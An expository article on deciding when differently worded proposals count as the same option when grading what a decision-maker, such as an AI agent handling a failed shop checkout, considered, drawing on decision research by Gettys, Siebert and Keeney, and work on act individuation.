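# Deciding when two free-text alternatives count as the same option

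## Why an option count depends on what counts as the same

Grouping free-text alternatives means deciding which written suggestions for action amount to the same option. It comes up when someone wants to judge a decision by what the decision-maker considered, before the outcome is known. The decision-maker may be a person, a committee or an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that acts on its own, for example by changing the settings of a live website. The outcome of a single decision is weak evidence of its quality, because luck also affects the outcome. The alternatives the decision-maker weighed are also evidence, and a grader can examine them the same day.

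To use that evidence, the grader needs to compare it with a reference set, which is a list of the options that were open in the situation. No single author is likely to think of every option, so the grader pools written suggestions from several people and several AI models. Two people with the same action in mind will rarely write the same sentence. The pool therefore usually contains more suggestions than distinct options, and nobody knows how many more until someone has sorted them.

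Before there were AI agents, Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, spent six years studying the thinking that comes before a choice. Gettys (1983) pointed out in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* that decision theory usually starts from a problem whose possible actions and outcomes someone has already listed. A choice is then optimal only relative to that list, so a person can pick the best item on a poor list and still choose badly. Gettys called making the list "act generation", and people are only moderately good at it. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* cites several experiments in which college students working on realistic problems rarely came up with every action worth considering.

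### How many alternatives people miss

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that were personally important to the participants. Siebert and Keeney concluded from the first study that people identify less than half of their alternatives. The alternatives people overlooked were, on average, as good as the ones they found.

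Universität Bayreuth's *Entscheiden ohne Tunnelblick*, a German press release about the paper, describes that first study. About 200 bachelor's and master's students, in business or related subjects, wrote down what an intern could do to get the most out of an internship. All of them had done an internship or were planning one, according to Siebert and Keeney in *Decisions* (2020). The researchers then showed them a "master list" of possible actions and asked which were relevant and how good each one was. The students had thought of 37% of the actions they marked as relevant. Only 44% of them had thought of the action they rated best, and 10% had thought of all their top three.

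In one case from the study, an intern decides halfway through his internship that he would like to stay on full-time. Most students suggested that he work longer, try harder or take on responsibility. They did not think of asking the boss what he would have to do in the remaining months to improve his chances. Siebert considers asking the boss by far the most promising option, because extra effort achieves little if the boss doesn't know that the intern wants the job.

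The 37% is the share of relevant items on the master list that match something the student wrote. Both the total and the number matched depend on a rule for sameness, because the total depends on how finely the researchers divided the list and the number matched depends on what counts as a match.

Suppose the four answers above were the whole master list and every student found all four relevant. Anna wrote only "work longer", so she found one of the four, or 25%. Ben wrote "work longer", "try harder" and "take on responsibility", so he found 75%. Now suppose the researchers decide that Ben's three answers are all ways of performing better, and merge them into one item. The list shrinks to two items, and Anna and Ben have each found one of them. Both now score 50%, though their answers haven't changed.

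The size of an improvement also depends on what counts as the same option. Universität Bayreuth reports that in further tests with about 400 students, those who had their goals clearly in view found twice as many alternatives as those who had not thought about their goals. This is a smaller gain if many of the extra alternatives were further ways of trying harder rather than new approaches.

Matching can also be loose. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) had earlier used a similar procedure to study objectives (what people want a decision to achieve) instead of alternatives. Participants listed objectives from memory, then went through a master list and decided for themselves which items corresponded to something on their own list. One entry could match several items, and several entries could match the same item. In the third experiment, 28 MBA students choosing a summer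 internship marked an average of 14.8 objectives as relevant and matched 6.8 of these, or 46%, to their own lists.

Some of the matches seem implausible. One student matched having multicultural and multidisciplinary coworkers to the chance to interact with senior managers. Another matched a good chance of a full-time offer to finding out whether the field was right for them. Bond and colleagues accepted every match as given, and thought the procedure made people's lists look more complete than they were. If each student had lost one doubtful match, the share would have dropped from 46% to 39%.

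Their experiments also give a good reason for pooling. For the first one, about choosing a business school, the researchers drew up a master list of 28 items by brainstorming, discussing it among themselves and talking to former MBA students. The list still lacked three items that participants wrin often enough for the researchers to add them to the next experiment's list: alumni support, the diversity of students and faculty, and even the school's ranking. But pooling also requires deciding which answers count as the same. The internship list, which drew on both the students' answers and the researchers' own analysis, had separate items for enhancing a résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers offering full-time jobs, which a stricter editor might have merged.

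Whether someone searched too narrowly depends on how their options are counted. Siebert and Keeney describe a family that enjoyed a holiday on Corfu last year and now considers Corfu, Rhodes, Samos and Crete, but not Spain, Turkey or the North Sea. If each island is an option, the family has four, which seems a reasonable number. Their search can be criticized as too narrow only if the four islands count as more or less one option, a Greek island.

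### A failed checkout

An invented case will serve from here on. An online shop put out a new release of its software this morning, and since then the checkout has failed for 8% of customers. An AI agent is on duty and has to decide what to do. To build a reference set, the grader asks several engineers and several AI models what the agent could do, and gets back 20 proposals. A proposal is one piece of free text that suggests something to do, as it stands before any merging. Six of them read:

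- "Roll back this morning's release."
- "Put yesterday's build back up."
- "Redeploy the last version that worked."
- "Turn the new checkout feature off and leave everything else live."
- "Find the bug, patch it, ship the patch."
- "Take orders over the phone for now."

Most engineers would read the first three as the same instruction. The fourth is similar because it also takes new code away from customers, but it leaves the rest of the morning's release in place. The last two are clearly different. Sorting all 20 this way gives the following table.

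| Strategy | Variant | Times proposed |
|---|---|---|
| UNDO (8 proposals) | Roll back the release | 5 |
| | Switch the feature off | 2 |
| | Revert only the payment change | 1 |
| REPAIR (4) | Ship a fix | 3 |
| | Raise the timeout, so that the checkout waits longer for a payment to go through | 1 |
| ROUTE ROUND (3) | Use the backup payment provider | 2 |
| | Take orders by phone | 1 |
| LIMIT (2) | Close the checkout | 1 |
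| | Send only 10% of traffic to the new version | 1 |
| INVESTIGATE (2) | Find the cause before changing anything | 2 |
| COMPENSATE (1) | Compensate the affected customers | 1 |

An option is a group of proposals that the grader treats as the same course of action. At the broad level, an option is a strategy, which is a general approach such as undoing the release. At the fine level, an option is a variant, which is a particular way of carrying out a strategy, such as switching the feature off. The strategies INVESTIGATE and COMPENSATE have only one variant each, so each counts as one option at either level.

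A grouping divides all the proposals into options, with each proposal in exactly one group. There are about 52 trillion ways to group 20 proposals, nearly all of them absurd. A grader can make two kinds of error. A false split puts two proposals for the same option into different groups, as when a grader counts "Put yesterday's build back up" and "Roll back this morning's release" as separate options. A false merge puts proposals for different options into one group, as when a grader groups the rollback with shipping a fix because both get the checkout working again.

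Both errors depend on the level at which options are grouped. Grouping the rollback with the feature switch is a false merge if each group should be a single variant, but correct if each group should be a single strategy.

### What a rule for sameness has to do

Graders often do not build a grouping in one go. They look at two proposals at a time and ask whether they are the same. The answers fit together into a grouping only if "the same" is what mathematicians call an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties:

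- It is reflexive: every proposal is the same as itself.
- It is symmetric: if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A.
- It is transitive: if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

To see why this is enough, we can compare the group of all proposals that are the same as A with the group of all proposals that are the same as B. If some proposal C is in both groups, then A is the same as C, and B is the same as C. By symmetry C is the same as B, so by transitivity A is the same as B. Anything the same as A is then also the same as B, and vice versa, so the two groups are identical. Different groups therefore have no members in common, and reflexivity guarantees that every proposal belongs to a group, even if it is the only member.

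Conversely, in any grouping, the relation "is in the same group as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. So a relation that lacks one of these properties cannot correspond to any grouping.

Some natural ways of comparing proposals are not symmetric or not transitive. "Is a way of doing" is not symmetric. Switching the feature off is a way of undoing the release, but the reverse is not true. "Is much like" is not transitive. Suppose a pool contains proposals to send 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of traffic to the new version. Each is much like its neighbours, yet sending 0% is effectively a rollback and sending 100% is doing nothing. A grader who merged every close pair would end up counting the rollback and inaction as a single option.

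Suppose a grader compares three proposals and judges that A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but A is different from C. No grouping is consistent with all three judgments. Putting all three in one group treats A and C as the same, while grouping B with only A separates B from C. The option count could therefore be one or two, depending on which grouping the grader chooses.

For the checkout pool, at least three relations are equivalence relations. "Has the same wording as" gives 20 groups, because no two of the texts are identical. "Is the same variant as" gives 11, and "is the same strategy as" gives 6. Requiring an equivalence relation excludes some rules for sameness, but it doesn't determine which of these three to use.

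There is a case for each count. Counting twenty options takes no judgment, and differences in wording are sometimes real. For example, if yesterday's build was already faulty, restoring it and redeploying the last version that worked are different actions with different results. A count of eleven suits the engineer, who needs to know whether to remove everything that went out this morning, including the parts that work, or only the payment change. A count of six suits a manager who mainly wants to know whether the shop will undo the release, repair it or keep selling some other way. The grouping also affects the agent's grade and the estimate of how many options nobody has named.

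Graders can also agree on the number of strategies but group the proposals differently. Sending only 10% of traffic to the new version puts the other 90% of customers back on the old one, so a grader could reasonably call that a partial UNDO and move it there from LIMIT. There would still be six strategies, but UNDO would have nine proposals instead of eight, and LIMIT would have only one, closing the checkout.

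## What a single option is and what makes two the same

The 20 proposals for the failed checkout are tidier than most answers to an open question. Suppose another engineer had written, "Payments always break when we rush. I'd roll it back, email everyone whose order failed, and if that doesn't help, go over to the backup provider." This answer contains a complaint, an unexplained "it" and up to three actions. A grader who compares all of it with "Roll back this morning's release" will probably call the two different, but one who stops reading after "I'd roll it back" will call them the same. So the grader has to decide what counts as one proposal before deciding which proposals match.

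### From an answer to a proposal

When comparing two options, we can first remove the reasons given for them. "Payments always break when we rush" explains why the engineer wants a rollback, but it doesn't change what anyone would do. But we have to keep any phrase that limits the action. In "Close the checkout until the bank replies," the phrase "until the bank replies" determines when the agent reopens it.

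Next, the grader fills in what the writer took for granted. The philosopher Donald Davidson's analysis of action sentences, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, provides a template. Davidson read "Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at 12am" as a list of facts about one event: it was a buttering, Donald did it, it was done to the toast, and it happened in the bathroom and at 12am. In the same way, "roll it back" becomes an action (roll back), an actor (the agent on duty), an object (this morning's release) and a time (now). The grader should fill only the gaps that the context settles. If the writer left open whether to restore the database too, guessing would turn a general proposal into a specific one the writer didn't make.

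Health researchers have an established procedure for cleaning up lists of ideas. In group concept mapping, a method for organizing many people's ideas on a topic, participants complete the same unfinished sentence, usually with one to five ideas each. The researchers then remove off-topic ideas, split compound ones, merge those that are identical or nearly so, and correct the grammar. *IdeaDistiller* (Qwaider, Speicher and colleagues, 2026) calls this step idea synthesis. It takes judgment, and teams organize it differently. In one study the paper cites, five people looked for redundant ideas independently before agreeing on which to keep.

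Across the nine datasets in *IdeaDistiller*, researchers reduced 3,833 ideas to 767, or about five to one, not counting exact duplicates. The ratio varied a lot, with 525 ideas about cancer rehabilitation cut to 67 but 121 ideas about a cancer support centre cut only to 72. These figures are a poor guide to how repetitive people are, because researchers usually aim for at most 100 ideas so that participants can sort them afterwards. Two of the nine final lists have exactly 100 ideas and none has more. A grader counting distinct options can follow the same steps but shouldn't aim for a set number.

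Merging and removing can also hide a distinct idea. In the dataset on drug abuse, three statements proposed background checks, for example when someone applies for a licence, but the final list of 75 ideas doesn't mention them. The researchers considered them out of scope and loosely related to two ideas on the list, one about mandatory rehabilitation and one about holding addicts accountable. Qwaider and colleagues think a study with a different focus could well have kept background checks as a separate idea. They see synthesis as interpretation, with no objective "ground truth" to discover. A grader should at least keep every original answer with a note of what happened to it and why, so that others can see which proposals disappeared.

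### Bundles, sequences and waiting

"Roll back and email customers" joins two compatible acts. *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson, 2024), a philosophy paper about judging acts by their outcomes, requires a set of alternatives to be mutually exclusive (the agent can do at most one) and jointly exhaustive (the agent cannot avoid doing at least one). If an agent can do both acts, it doesn't have to choose between them unless we restate them as "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

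Restating every option this way quickly produces too many alternatives. Rolling back and emailing give four: both, neither, or either one alone. If the agent could freely combine the 11 variants in the checkout pool, there would be 2¹¹ = 2,048 alternatives. Some combinations make no sense, but even a tenth of the total would be too many to compare with what the agent considered. Listing the separate acts in a reference set is more practical, even though some of them can go together.

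The grader should split a bundle if each part would be worth considering without the other. Emailing customers counts as its own option, since the shop could do it whatever happens to the release. "Find the bug, patch it, ship the patch" is one option, because the engineer wants to find the bug in order to patch it. "Find the cause before changing anything" is a separate option even though it also involves looking for the bug, because choosing it means leaving the site unchanged until the cause is found.

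Automated planning, in which software searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal, offers another way to handle bundles. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) describes a version of the problem in which a planner may leave out a plan only if its list already contains a plan made from a subset of the same actions. If the goal is a working checkout and "roll back" is on the list, the planner can drop "roll back and email customers". This makes sense for a planner because the email doesn't help fix the checkout, but the shop would lose an idea that helps its customers.

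The order of the steps can matter too. According to *Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024), most planning research had assumed either that every change of order makes a new plan or that none does. Their method lets the user name a set of actions whose order matters. Two plans are equivalent if they contain the same actions, each the same number of times, and the actions in the named set come in the same order. This is an equivalence relation, so it divides plans into separate groups.

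Suppose a shop plans to close its checkout, roll back a release and email customers. The three steps can come in six orders, which count as six options if every order matters and one if none does. If the shop cares only whether it closes the checkout before or after the rollback, because closing first spares customers the failures while the rollback runs, there are two options. Deleting the email from all six sequences leaves three that read "close, roll back" and three that read "roll back, close".

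The effect can be far larger. Katz and colleagues used 1,555 planning problems from international competitions and chose the order-sensitive actions by hand for each type of problem. In the most extreme case, about 4 million optimal plans were reduced to 8. Their reasons for letting the user decide which orders matter include that the formal description of the task may omit a fact that makes one order fail, or may omit the user's preferences. Both reasons apply at least as much to an engineer's one-line proposal.

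Conditional plans come in two kinds. Some contain a fallback, such as "Roll back, and if that doesn't help, use the backup provider." The grader should split this into two proposals, because its author has thought of both acts. Other plans wait for a trigger, such as "If failures pass 15%, close the checkout." Failures are at 8%, so the agent would watch the rate for now and close the checkout only if it passed 15%. That is one option, distinct from closing the checkout immediately.

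A list of options that omits "do nothing yet" is not exhaustive, because the agent can leave the site as it is. Gustafsson also notes, following Jeremy Bentham, that whether an act is positive or negative depends on how it is described, since "stay sober" is the same as "don't get drunk". Likewise, "leave the release up" is the same as "don't roll back". A proposal to wait and find something out is more than inaction. For the checkout, the grader can leave plain inaction out of the 11 variants and use it as the baseline for judging everything else.

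Some proposals are too general to judge. In an example from Gustafsson, walking while talking is better than not walking, and not walking is better than walking in silence, but if the person walked, they would do so in silence. If the only alternatives are walking and not walking, walking is wrong. If walking with and without talking are listed separately, walking while talking is best and not walking is wrong. "Undo the change" is also too general, because it could mean removing the whole release or only the payment code. The grader should mark such a proposal as vague instead of assigning it to the most popular variant.

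### Four tests on the same three pairs

Once the proposals are in comparable form, the grader needs a test of whether two of them match. The table below applies four candidate tests to three pairs. Each pair consists of "Roll back this morning's release" and the proposal at the top of the column.

| Test | "Put yesterday's build back up" | "Turn the new checkout feature off and leave everything else live" | "Find the bug, patch it, ship the patch" |
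|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Same, if yesterday's build was live until this morning | Different | Different |
| Same act | Same | Different | Different |
| Same consequences | Same | Depends on the objectives | Depends on the objectives |
| Functional equivalence | Same | Different for an engineer, perhaps not for a manager | Different |

Two texts have the **same meaning** if each entails the other, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. Two-way entailment is an equivalence relation, and the grader can apply it without knowing what the shop wants or predicting what will happen. Software can also estimate it, which is useful for large pools.

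Requiring each text to entail the other is very strict. "Roll back this morning's release" and "Put yesterday's build back up" entail each other only if the grader adds the fact that yesterday's build was live until this morning. If a build from last week had been live instead, someone could accept the first and reject the second. Extra detail also breaks the match. In Davidson's example, "Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom" entails "Donald buttered the toast", but not the reverse. Likewise, "Roll back the release and tell the support desk when it's done" doesn't match "Roll back the release", though few engineers would call it a different option.

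The grader can compare the acts that the options describe instead of their wording, checking who acts, what they do and to what, when, and with what resources. Philosophers have long disagreed about when two descriptions refer to the same act. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man working a lever to pump poisoned water into a house. He moves his hands, pumps water and poisons the people inside. For Anscombe and Davidson, this is one act with three descriptions. Alvin Goldman counted three acts, because he held that acts are identical only if they share all their properties.

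Both views have odd results. Goldman's view implies that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs several acts at once: pumping, pumping while smiling, and pumping at noon. Anscombe thought this was like counting the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men, when Dickens wrote both. She and Davidson treat the man's moving his hands and his poisoning people as one act. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, so their view implies that he moved his hands before he moved his hands.

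*Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, gives another of Goldman's examples. John plays the piano, which wakes Smith and sends Jones to sleep. It seems true that John's playing woke Smith, and false that his putting Jones to sleep woke Smith, so the playing and the putting to sleep can't be the same act. One reply is that it is odd but true to say that his putting Jones to sleep woke Smith, because he put Jones to sleep by playing the piano. One intermediate view, which David Charles attributes to Aristotle, distinguishes acts by the capacities they use, so that moving one's hands quickly is the same act as moving one's hands, but poisoning someone is a different act.

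A grader doesn't have to settle this dispute, which is mostly about acts already performed. After a successful rollback, "the agent rolled back the release" and "the agent got the checkout working" may well describe one event. They are different as proposals, because an agent could also get the checkout working with a patch. A grader should compare proposals by what someone would do on receiving them. An engineer told to roll back this morning's release and one told to put yesterday's build back up would run the same commands. The grader can therefore merge those two instructions, as Anscombe and Davidson would, without also merging an aim with one of the ways to achieve it.

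This is a good practical test, but the grader still has to decide which differences between acts matter. It doesn't matter to the shop which of two engineers types the command, but the timing can matter a lot. If customers attempt 600 checkouts an hour and 8% fail, 48 fail every hour, so waiting twelve hours to roll back would add 576 failed checkouts.

**Same consequences.** The obvious remedy, and common advice in decision analysis, is to count only the differences that affect the outcomes the decision maker cares about. The University of Texas's McCombs School of Business tells managers that alternatives should differ "in ways that truly matter". It also tells them to keep the number manageable, and says that 15 alternatives are not better than four. That is sensible for a list someone has to choose from, but a reference set has a different purpose and can be longer.

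To apply the test, the grader needs the shop's objectives and a forecast for each option. Suppose a rollback takes 10 minutes, switching the feature off takes one minute and a patch takes four hours:

| | Failed checkouts until it works | Rest of the release stays live |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | 8 | No |
| Switch the feature off | 1 | Yes |
| Ship a fix | 192 | Yes |

If the shop wants only a working checkout by tomorrow morning, all three have the same consequences and count as one option. If it also cares whether failures stay below 50, the rollback and the feature switch count as one option and the fix as another. If instead it also cares about keeping the rest of the release, the feature switch and the fix count as one option and the rollback as another. If it cares about both, there are three options.

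The result is therefore only as good as the list of objectives. Using the backup payment provider might also take one minute and leave the rest of the release live, so it would match the feature switch in both columns. But the provider might charge a higher fee or require a month's contract, while the agent can turn a feature back on in a minute. Cost and reversibility have to be on the list, or the grader will merge options the shop would want to keep separate. People do forget objectives, as the MBA students in the study by Bond and colleagues did.

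The other weakness of comparing options by their consequences is that it relies on forecasts. Switching the feature off works only if the feature caused the failures, and when the decision is made, nobody knows whether it did. Two graders who disagree about the cause will group the options differently, even if they agree on what the shop wants. So I would not use consequences as the only test when grading a decision before its result is known.

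**Functional equivalence.** Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) propose a definition based on the reader in *NOVELTYBENCH*, a test of how varied language models' answers are. They count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. The definition is easy to understand, and they were able to train a classifier on people's judgments of pairs.

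The grader has to say who the reader is, because whether a second option adds anything depends on the reader. An engineer who has read "Roll back this morning's release" gains nothing from "Put yesterday's build back up", but does gain from the feature switch, which keeps the rest of the release. A manager who only wants to know whether the new code is coming down may gain nothing from the feature switch.

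Two further problems arise when the texts are proposals. First, the benefit can go only one way. Someone who has read "Roll back the release" learns something from "Roll back the release but keep today's database, or we lose this morning's orders", but would learn nothing if they read the two in the opposite order. A grader who wants a symmetric relation has to ask the question both ways and count the proposals as the same only if neither adds anything to the other. Second, a bad idea may benefit nobody. Deleting the customer database is useless as a response to the failures, but it is clearly a different act from rolling back, so whether an option is already in the reference set is a separate question from whether it is worth having there.

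### Writing the test for the decision

A single definition of "different" may not suit every kind of question. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) divided requests to language models into eight categories and defined the term separately for each. Two answers to a maths problem, for example, count as different if they use different methods, even though they should reach the same result. For creative writing, the differences that count include genre, tone and point of view.

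They then checked the definitions with 22 annotators, who labelled 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o as "same" or "different". Half the annotators received only a general instruction to mark a pair as different if a user would likely find the answers meaningfully different. The other 11 saw the definition for the relevant category. The pairs covered seven categories, with 15 in each. The researchers dropped the maths pairs because several annotators had trouble following them.

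The two groups mostly gave the same labels. The correlation between their majority votes was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The specific definitions also made little difference to how often annotators agreed with each other overall. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66 with the general instruction and 0.67 with the specific definitions. With the specific definitions, agreement rose from 0.43 to 0.74 for requests such as picking a random number, but fell from 0.70 to 0.49 for advice and opinions. Agreement on creative writing was low in both cases, at 0.26 and 0.33.

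For software, by contrast, the results favour specific definitions. Three language models given the category definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority vote of the annotators who had only the general instruction. The classifier from NoveltyBench, which applies one general definition to everything, reached 0.60. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions, because the three models were also much larger than the classifier. A fairer test would have given the same models the general instruction.

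Even with a definition for each category, a grader must decide which category a question belongs to. Asking what to do about a failing checkout could count as problem-solving or as advice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practical guidance can fall under either. Under their definition for problem-solving, two responses are equivalent if they give the same answer and use the same strategy, so the rollback and the feature switch are different. Under their definition for advice, responses are equivalent if they express the same viewpoint. Both proposals express the view that the new code should be taken out of service, so a grader could reasonably call them the same.

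It is safer to write the test for the particular decision. The act test is the best starting point, because it needs fewer forecasts than the consequences test and tolerates differences in wording better than the meaning test. The decision maker's objectives then determine which differences between acts count. Stating these as categories, such as "minutes or hours", also avoids the chain of small steps that can link a rollback to doing nothing. For the checkout, the following definition sorts the 20 proposals into the 11 variants:

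> Two proposals are the same option if an engineer on duty, told to carry out either one, would do the same thing to the same part of the site or the business. We assume that yesterday's build worked and was live until this morning. Differences in wording, reasons, tools or which engineer does the work don't count. Proposals are different if they differ in which parts of this morning's release stay live, whether customers can still pay on the site, whether the work takes minutes or hours, whether it needs outside companies or other departments, or whether the shop can reverse it within an hour. Each act in an answer that would make sense alone counts as a separate proposal, including fallbacks, but steps that only prepare for a later step are grouped with it. Order matters only between closing the checkout and changing the live version. If it is unclear what the engineer would do, we mark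 the proposal as vague rather than guess.

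## Choosing the level: broad strategies or detailed variants

The checkout definition gives 11 options because of the differences it lists. A broader definition that sorted the proposals by strategy would give six and be just as consistent, so the grader still has to choose a level. "Undo the change" and "Revert only the payment change" are both sensible proposals, and the second is one way of doing the first.

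The grader shouldn't count broad strategies and detailed variants on one flat list, though. If a list contains "undo the change", "roll back the release" and "revert only the payment change", an agent that rolls back the release has done the first two. The length of the list then depends partly on how many people wrote in general terms. One solution is a tree, with general approaches at the top and particular actions at the bottom. Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma built several such trees from real answers in the early 1980s.

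### The act tree

Gettys gives two reasons why his group arranged people's answers in a three-level tree. To measure how well someone generates options, a researcher has to tell a new solution from a minor variation of an old one. There is also no limit to the acts a person could conceivably perform in a real situation, so nobody can list them all. The resulting tree was finite, though surprisingly large.

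Peter Engelmann and Gettys used such a tree in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* to find out whether experts also miss options, as college students had in earlier studies. Their experts were 12 graduate students in experimental psychology, who were asked what their own department could do to maintain a supply of talented and motivated graduate students. The students earned about $5 an hour and believed a departmental committee would use their ideas.

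Each student suggested actions until they ran out of ideas, then continued at the experimenter's request until they ran out again, typically after about 90 minutes in all. For the following week, the students logged any other actions that occurred to them. The first session produced 364 actions and the week added only 28, for a total of 392, or nearly 33 per student.

Two experimenters then independently looked for duplicates and merged actions only if both considered them duplicates. This left 180 actions.

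The average student's list contained 26 unique actions. Twelve lists of 26 make 312, far more than 180, so "unique" must mean that the same student hadn't already suggested the action. Of the 212 actions removed, about 80 were therefore repeats within one student's list, and about 132 were repeats of another student's idea.

Requiring both experimenters to agree prevents false merges but allows false splits. Suppose each experimenter spots 80% of the true duplicates, and each wrongly matches 5% of the pairs that are really different. If their errors are independent, the two rules compare as follows:

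| Rule for merging a pair | True duplicates merged | Different actions merged |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.25% |
| One is enough | 96% | 9.75% |

Some false splits seem to have survived in the published list. It includes "Have faculty keep abreast of everything the student does" and, six lines later, the same suggestion about "major professors". It also has separate entries for a program to orient new students and an orientation program with a handbook. The true number of distinct actions is probably somewhat below 180.

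Finally, the researchers placed the actions on a tree, with broad categories as "limbs", major actions within a category as "branches" and specific ideas as "twigs". One student's suggestion to offer a writing seminar is a twig on the branch "Improve departmental curricula", which belongs to the limb "Educate students and faculty". The tree has 5 limbs, 36 branches and 180 twigs. Engelmann and Gettys compared each student's own tree with this pooled one. They regarded the pooled tree as a minimum because more participants would have added to it.

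### How the level changes the result

The table gives the lowest and highest scores at each level, with the percentages worked out from the published tree.

| Level | In the pooled tree | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs | 5 | 4 (80%) | 5 (100%) |
| Branches | 36 | 8 (22%) | 26 (72%) |
| Twigs | 180 | 11 (6%) | 63 (35%) |

All three rows describe the same answers from the same 12 people. The students missed almost none of the limbs, but even the most productive student missed about two thirds of the twigs the group found.

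The limbs are too broad to tell these students apart. Nine of the twelve students covered every limb, and the other three missed only one, improving life outside academic work. The twigs are too detailed, since the branch on curricula alone has 16 of them, and covering only four or five is not a sign of poor thinking. Scoring by branch is most useful here because it separates the students without requiring every detail.

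The level mattered much less in the second experiment. The same graduate students and 12 undergraduates suggested what a Canadian student at the university could do if he had no money and the immigration rules didn't allow him to work.

| | Graduates | Undergraduates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw actions, whole group | 213 | 127 | 1.7 |
| Branches per person | 8.0 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Limbs per person | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

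The graduates are ahead by about the same proportion on every row. This tree has nine limbs, and the average graduate reached only five of them, so people could still differ at the broadest level. Before using a level, a grader can check whether nearly everyone covers every branch at that level. If they do, the level is too broad for comparing them.

The level can also determine whether a way of generating options looks successful. Gettys describes an experiment on the shortage of parking at the university, in which pairs of people typed their ideas in separate rooms. A computer passed each person's ideas to the other, and both believed the ideas they received came from an experimental AI program. These pairs produced 41% more actions than pairs whose members worked alone and had their lists pooled afterwards. But about two thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations of the partner's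 ideas, and without them the gain shrinks to about 15%.

In another of the group's experiments, some participants received general strategies as hints, while others received specific ways of carrying them out. People could turn a general hint into specific actions but were relatively bad at extracting the general idea from a specific hint and finding variations on it. So an engineer who proposes reverting the payment change may never have thought of removing anything else. Crediting that engineer with the whole UNDO strategy is generous, so it is worth recording the variants even if the final score uses strategies.

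### Would another tree give other results?

An obvious objection is that different people would draw the tree differently. Ten of the 12 graduate students suggested giving students more money, which also got the highest rating of any action. Engelmann and Gettys put it on the limb for motivating people, but it could just as well go on the limb for attracting good applicants.

Engelmann and Gettys accept that their tree is only one of several possible, but they say that Carol Manning, a member of the same laboratory, showed in 1981 that different ways of representing the same data give very similar measures of performance.

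Manning's study, which Gettys summarizes, used 43 suggestions for the parking problem. Sixty people rated how similar pairs of suggestions were, and a program used the average ratings to group the suggestions into seven clusters. Four were ways of increasing the space available, and the other three were alternative transport, rescheduling activities and enforcing the parking rules more strictly. Merging the four clusters about space would leave four groups instead of seven, so even a grouping made from ratings involves a choice of level. Cutting a similarity tree at a different level changes the count in the same way.

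The laboratory scored people on two trees, one based on this kind of cluster analysis and one drawn by an experimenter, and the results were very similar. (Gettys credits the comparison to another 1981 report, which he wrote with Manning and Jeff Casey.) This is reassuring, but a grader would need more evidence, because the comparison covered only the parking problem and the scores added up the values of each person's best ideas instead of counting options. Researchers had also adjusted the clustered tree by hand to fit in later suggestions, adding a limb for "flaky" acts such as issuing everyone with wings.

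Gettys suspected the results were similar because people performed so poorly that details like the choice of tree couldn't change the conclusion. Of the ten best ideas for the parking problem, nine each came from 10% of participants or fewer. Any reasonable tree will show that most people missed most of the good ideas, but the similar results don't prove that two particular people would rank in the same order whichever tree was used.

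An invented example using the parking tree shows how the order can change. The tree has separate limbs for building new spaces, finding spaces without building, group transport, individual transport and parking policy. The ratings followed more concrete categories than the ones Gettys's group had thought people might use, which were increasing supply, reducing demand and using existing spaces better. Those abstract categories would also make a sensible tree.

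Suppose Clara suggests a high-rise car park, borrowing church car parks, carpooling and cycling. David suggests a high-rise car park, carpooling and stricter enforcement.

| | Limbs on the laboratory's tree | Limbs on the supply-and-demand tree |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 4 | 2 |
| David | 3 | 3 |

Clara searched more broadly according to the first tree, but David did according to the second. So I would trust the Oklahoma result as evidence that people overlook a lot, but not for ranking two agents with close scores. The grader should also fix the tree before looking at what each agent considered, because the choice of tree can determine which agent scores higher.

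### The strategy table

Decision analysts, who help organizations make difficult choices, have another way of laying out alternatives. *Design Creative Alternatives*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a company deciding whether to close a factory or upgrade its technology. The company has more than two options, because upgrading involves several smaller decisions, such as which production lines to upgrade and when to start.

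A strategy table gives each of these smaller decisions a column and lists the possible choices underneath. Taking one choice from every column produces a complete plan. Analysts call such a plan a strategy, which is a more specific use of the word than in "the UNDO strategy". For the failed checkout, the table could look like this, with what happens by default in the first row:

| What happens to the new version? | How do customers pay? | When does the agent act? | What do affected customers get? |
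|---|---|---|---|
| All of it stays live | On the site, as usual | Now | Nothing extra |
| Roll back the release | Through the backup provider | After finding the cause | Compensation |
| Switch the feature off | By phone | | |
| Revert only the payment change | Not at all (checkout closed) | | |
| Ship a fix | | | |
| Raise the timeout | | | |
| Only 10% of traffic gets it | | | |

The table's 15 entries are four defaults and the 11 variants from the pool. They combine into 7 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 112 plans, some of which make no sense. Nobody has to list the plans, because any of them can be built from the columns.

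The columns help the grader tell variants of one strategy from separate strategies. The rollback, the feature switch and the payment revert all answer the question in the first column and differ only in how much of the new version they remove, so they are good candidates for variants. Rolling back and compensating customers answer different questions, and the shop can do both, so neither is a variant of the other.

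Sharing a column isn't enough to group two entries, however, since shipping a fix is in the same column as the rollback. Analysts often give a plan a theme and choose the entries that fit it. "Go back to what worked yesterday" fits the rollback, the feature switch and the payment revert. "Keep the new version and mend it" fits the fix and the longer timeout. Two plans with the same theme that differ in one column are variants, and that column's heading describes what differs.

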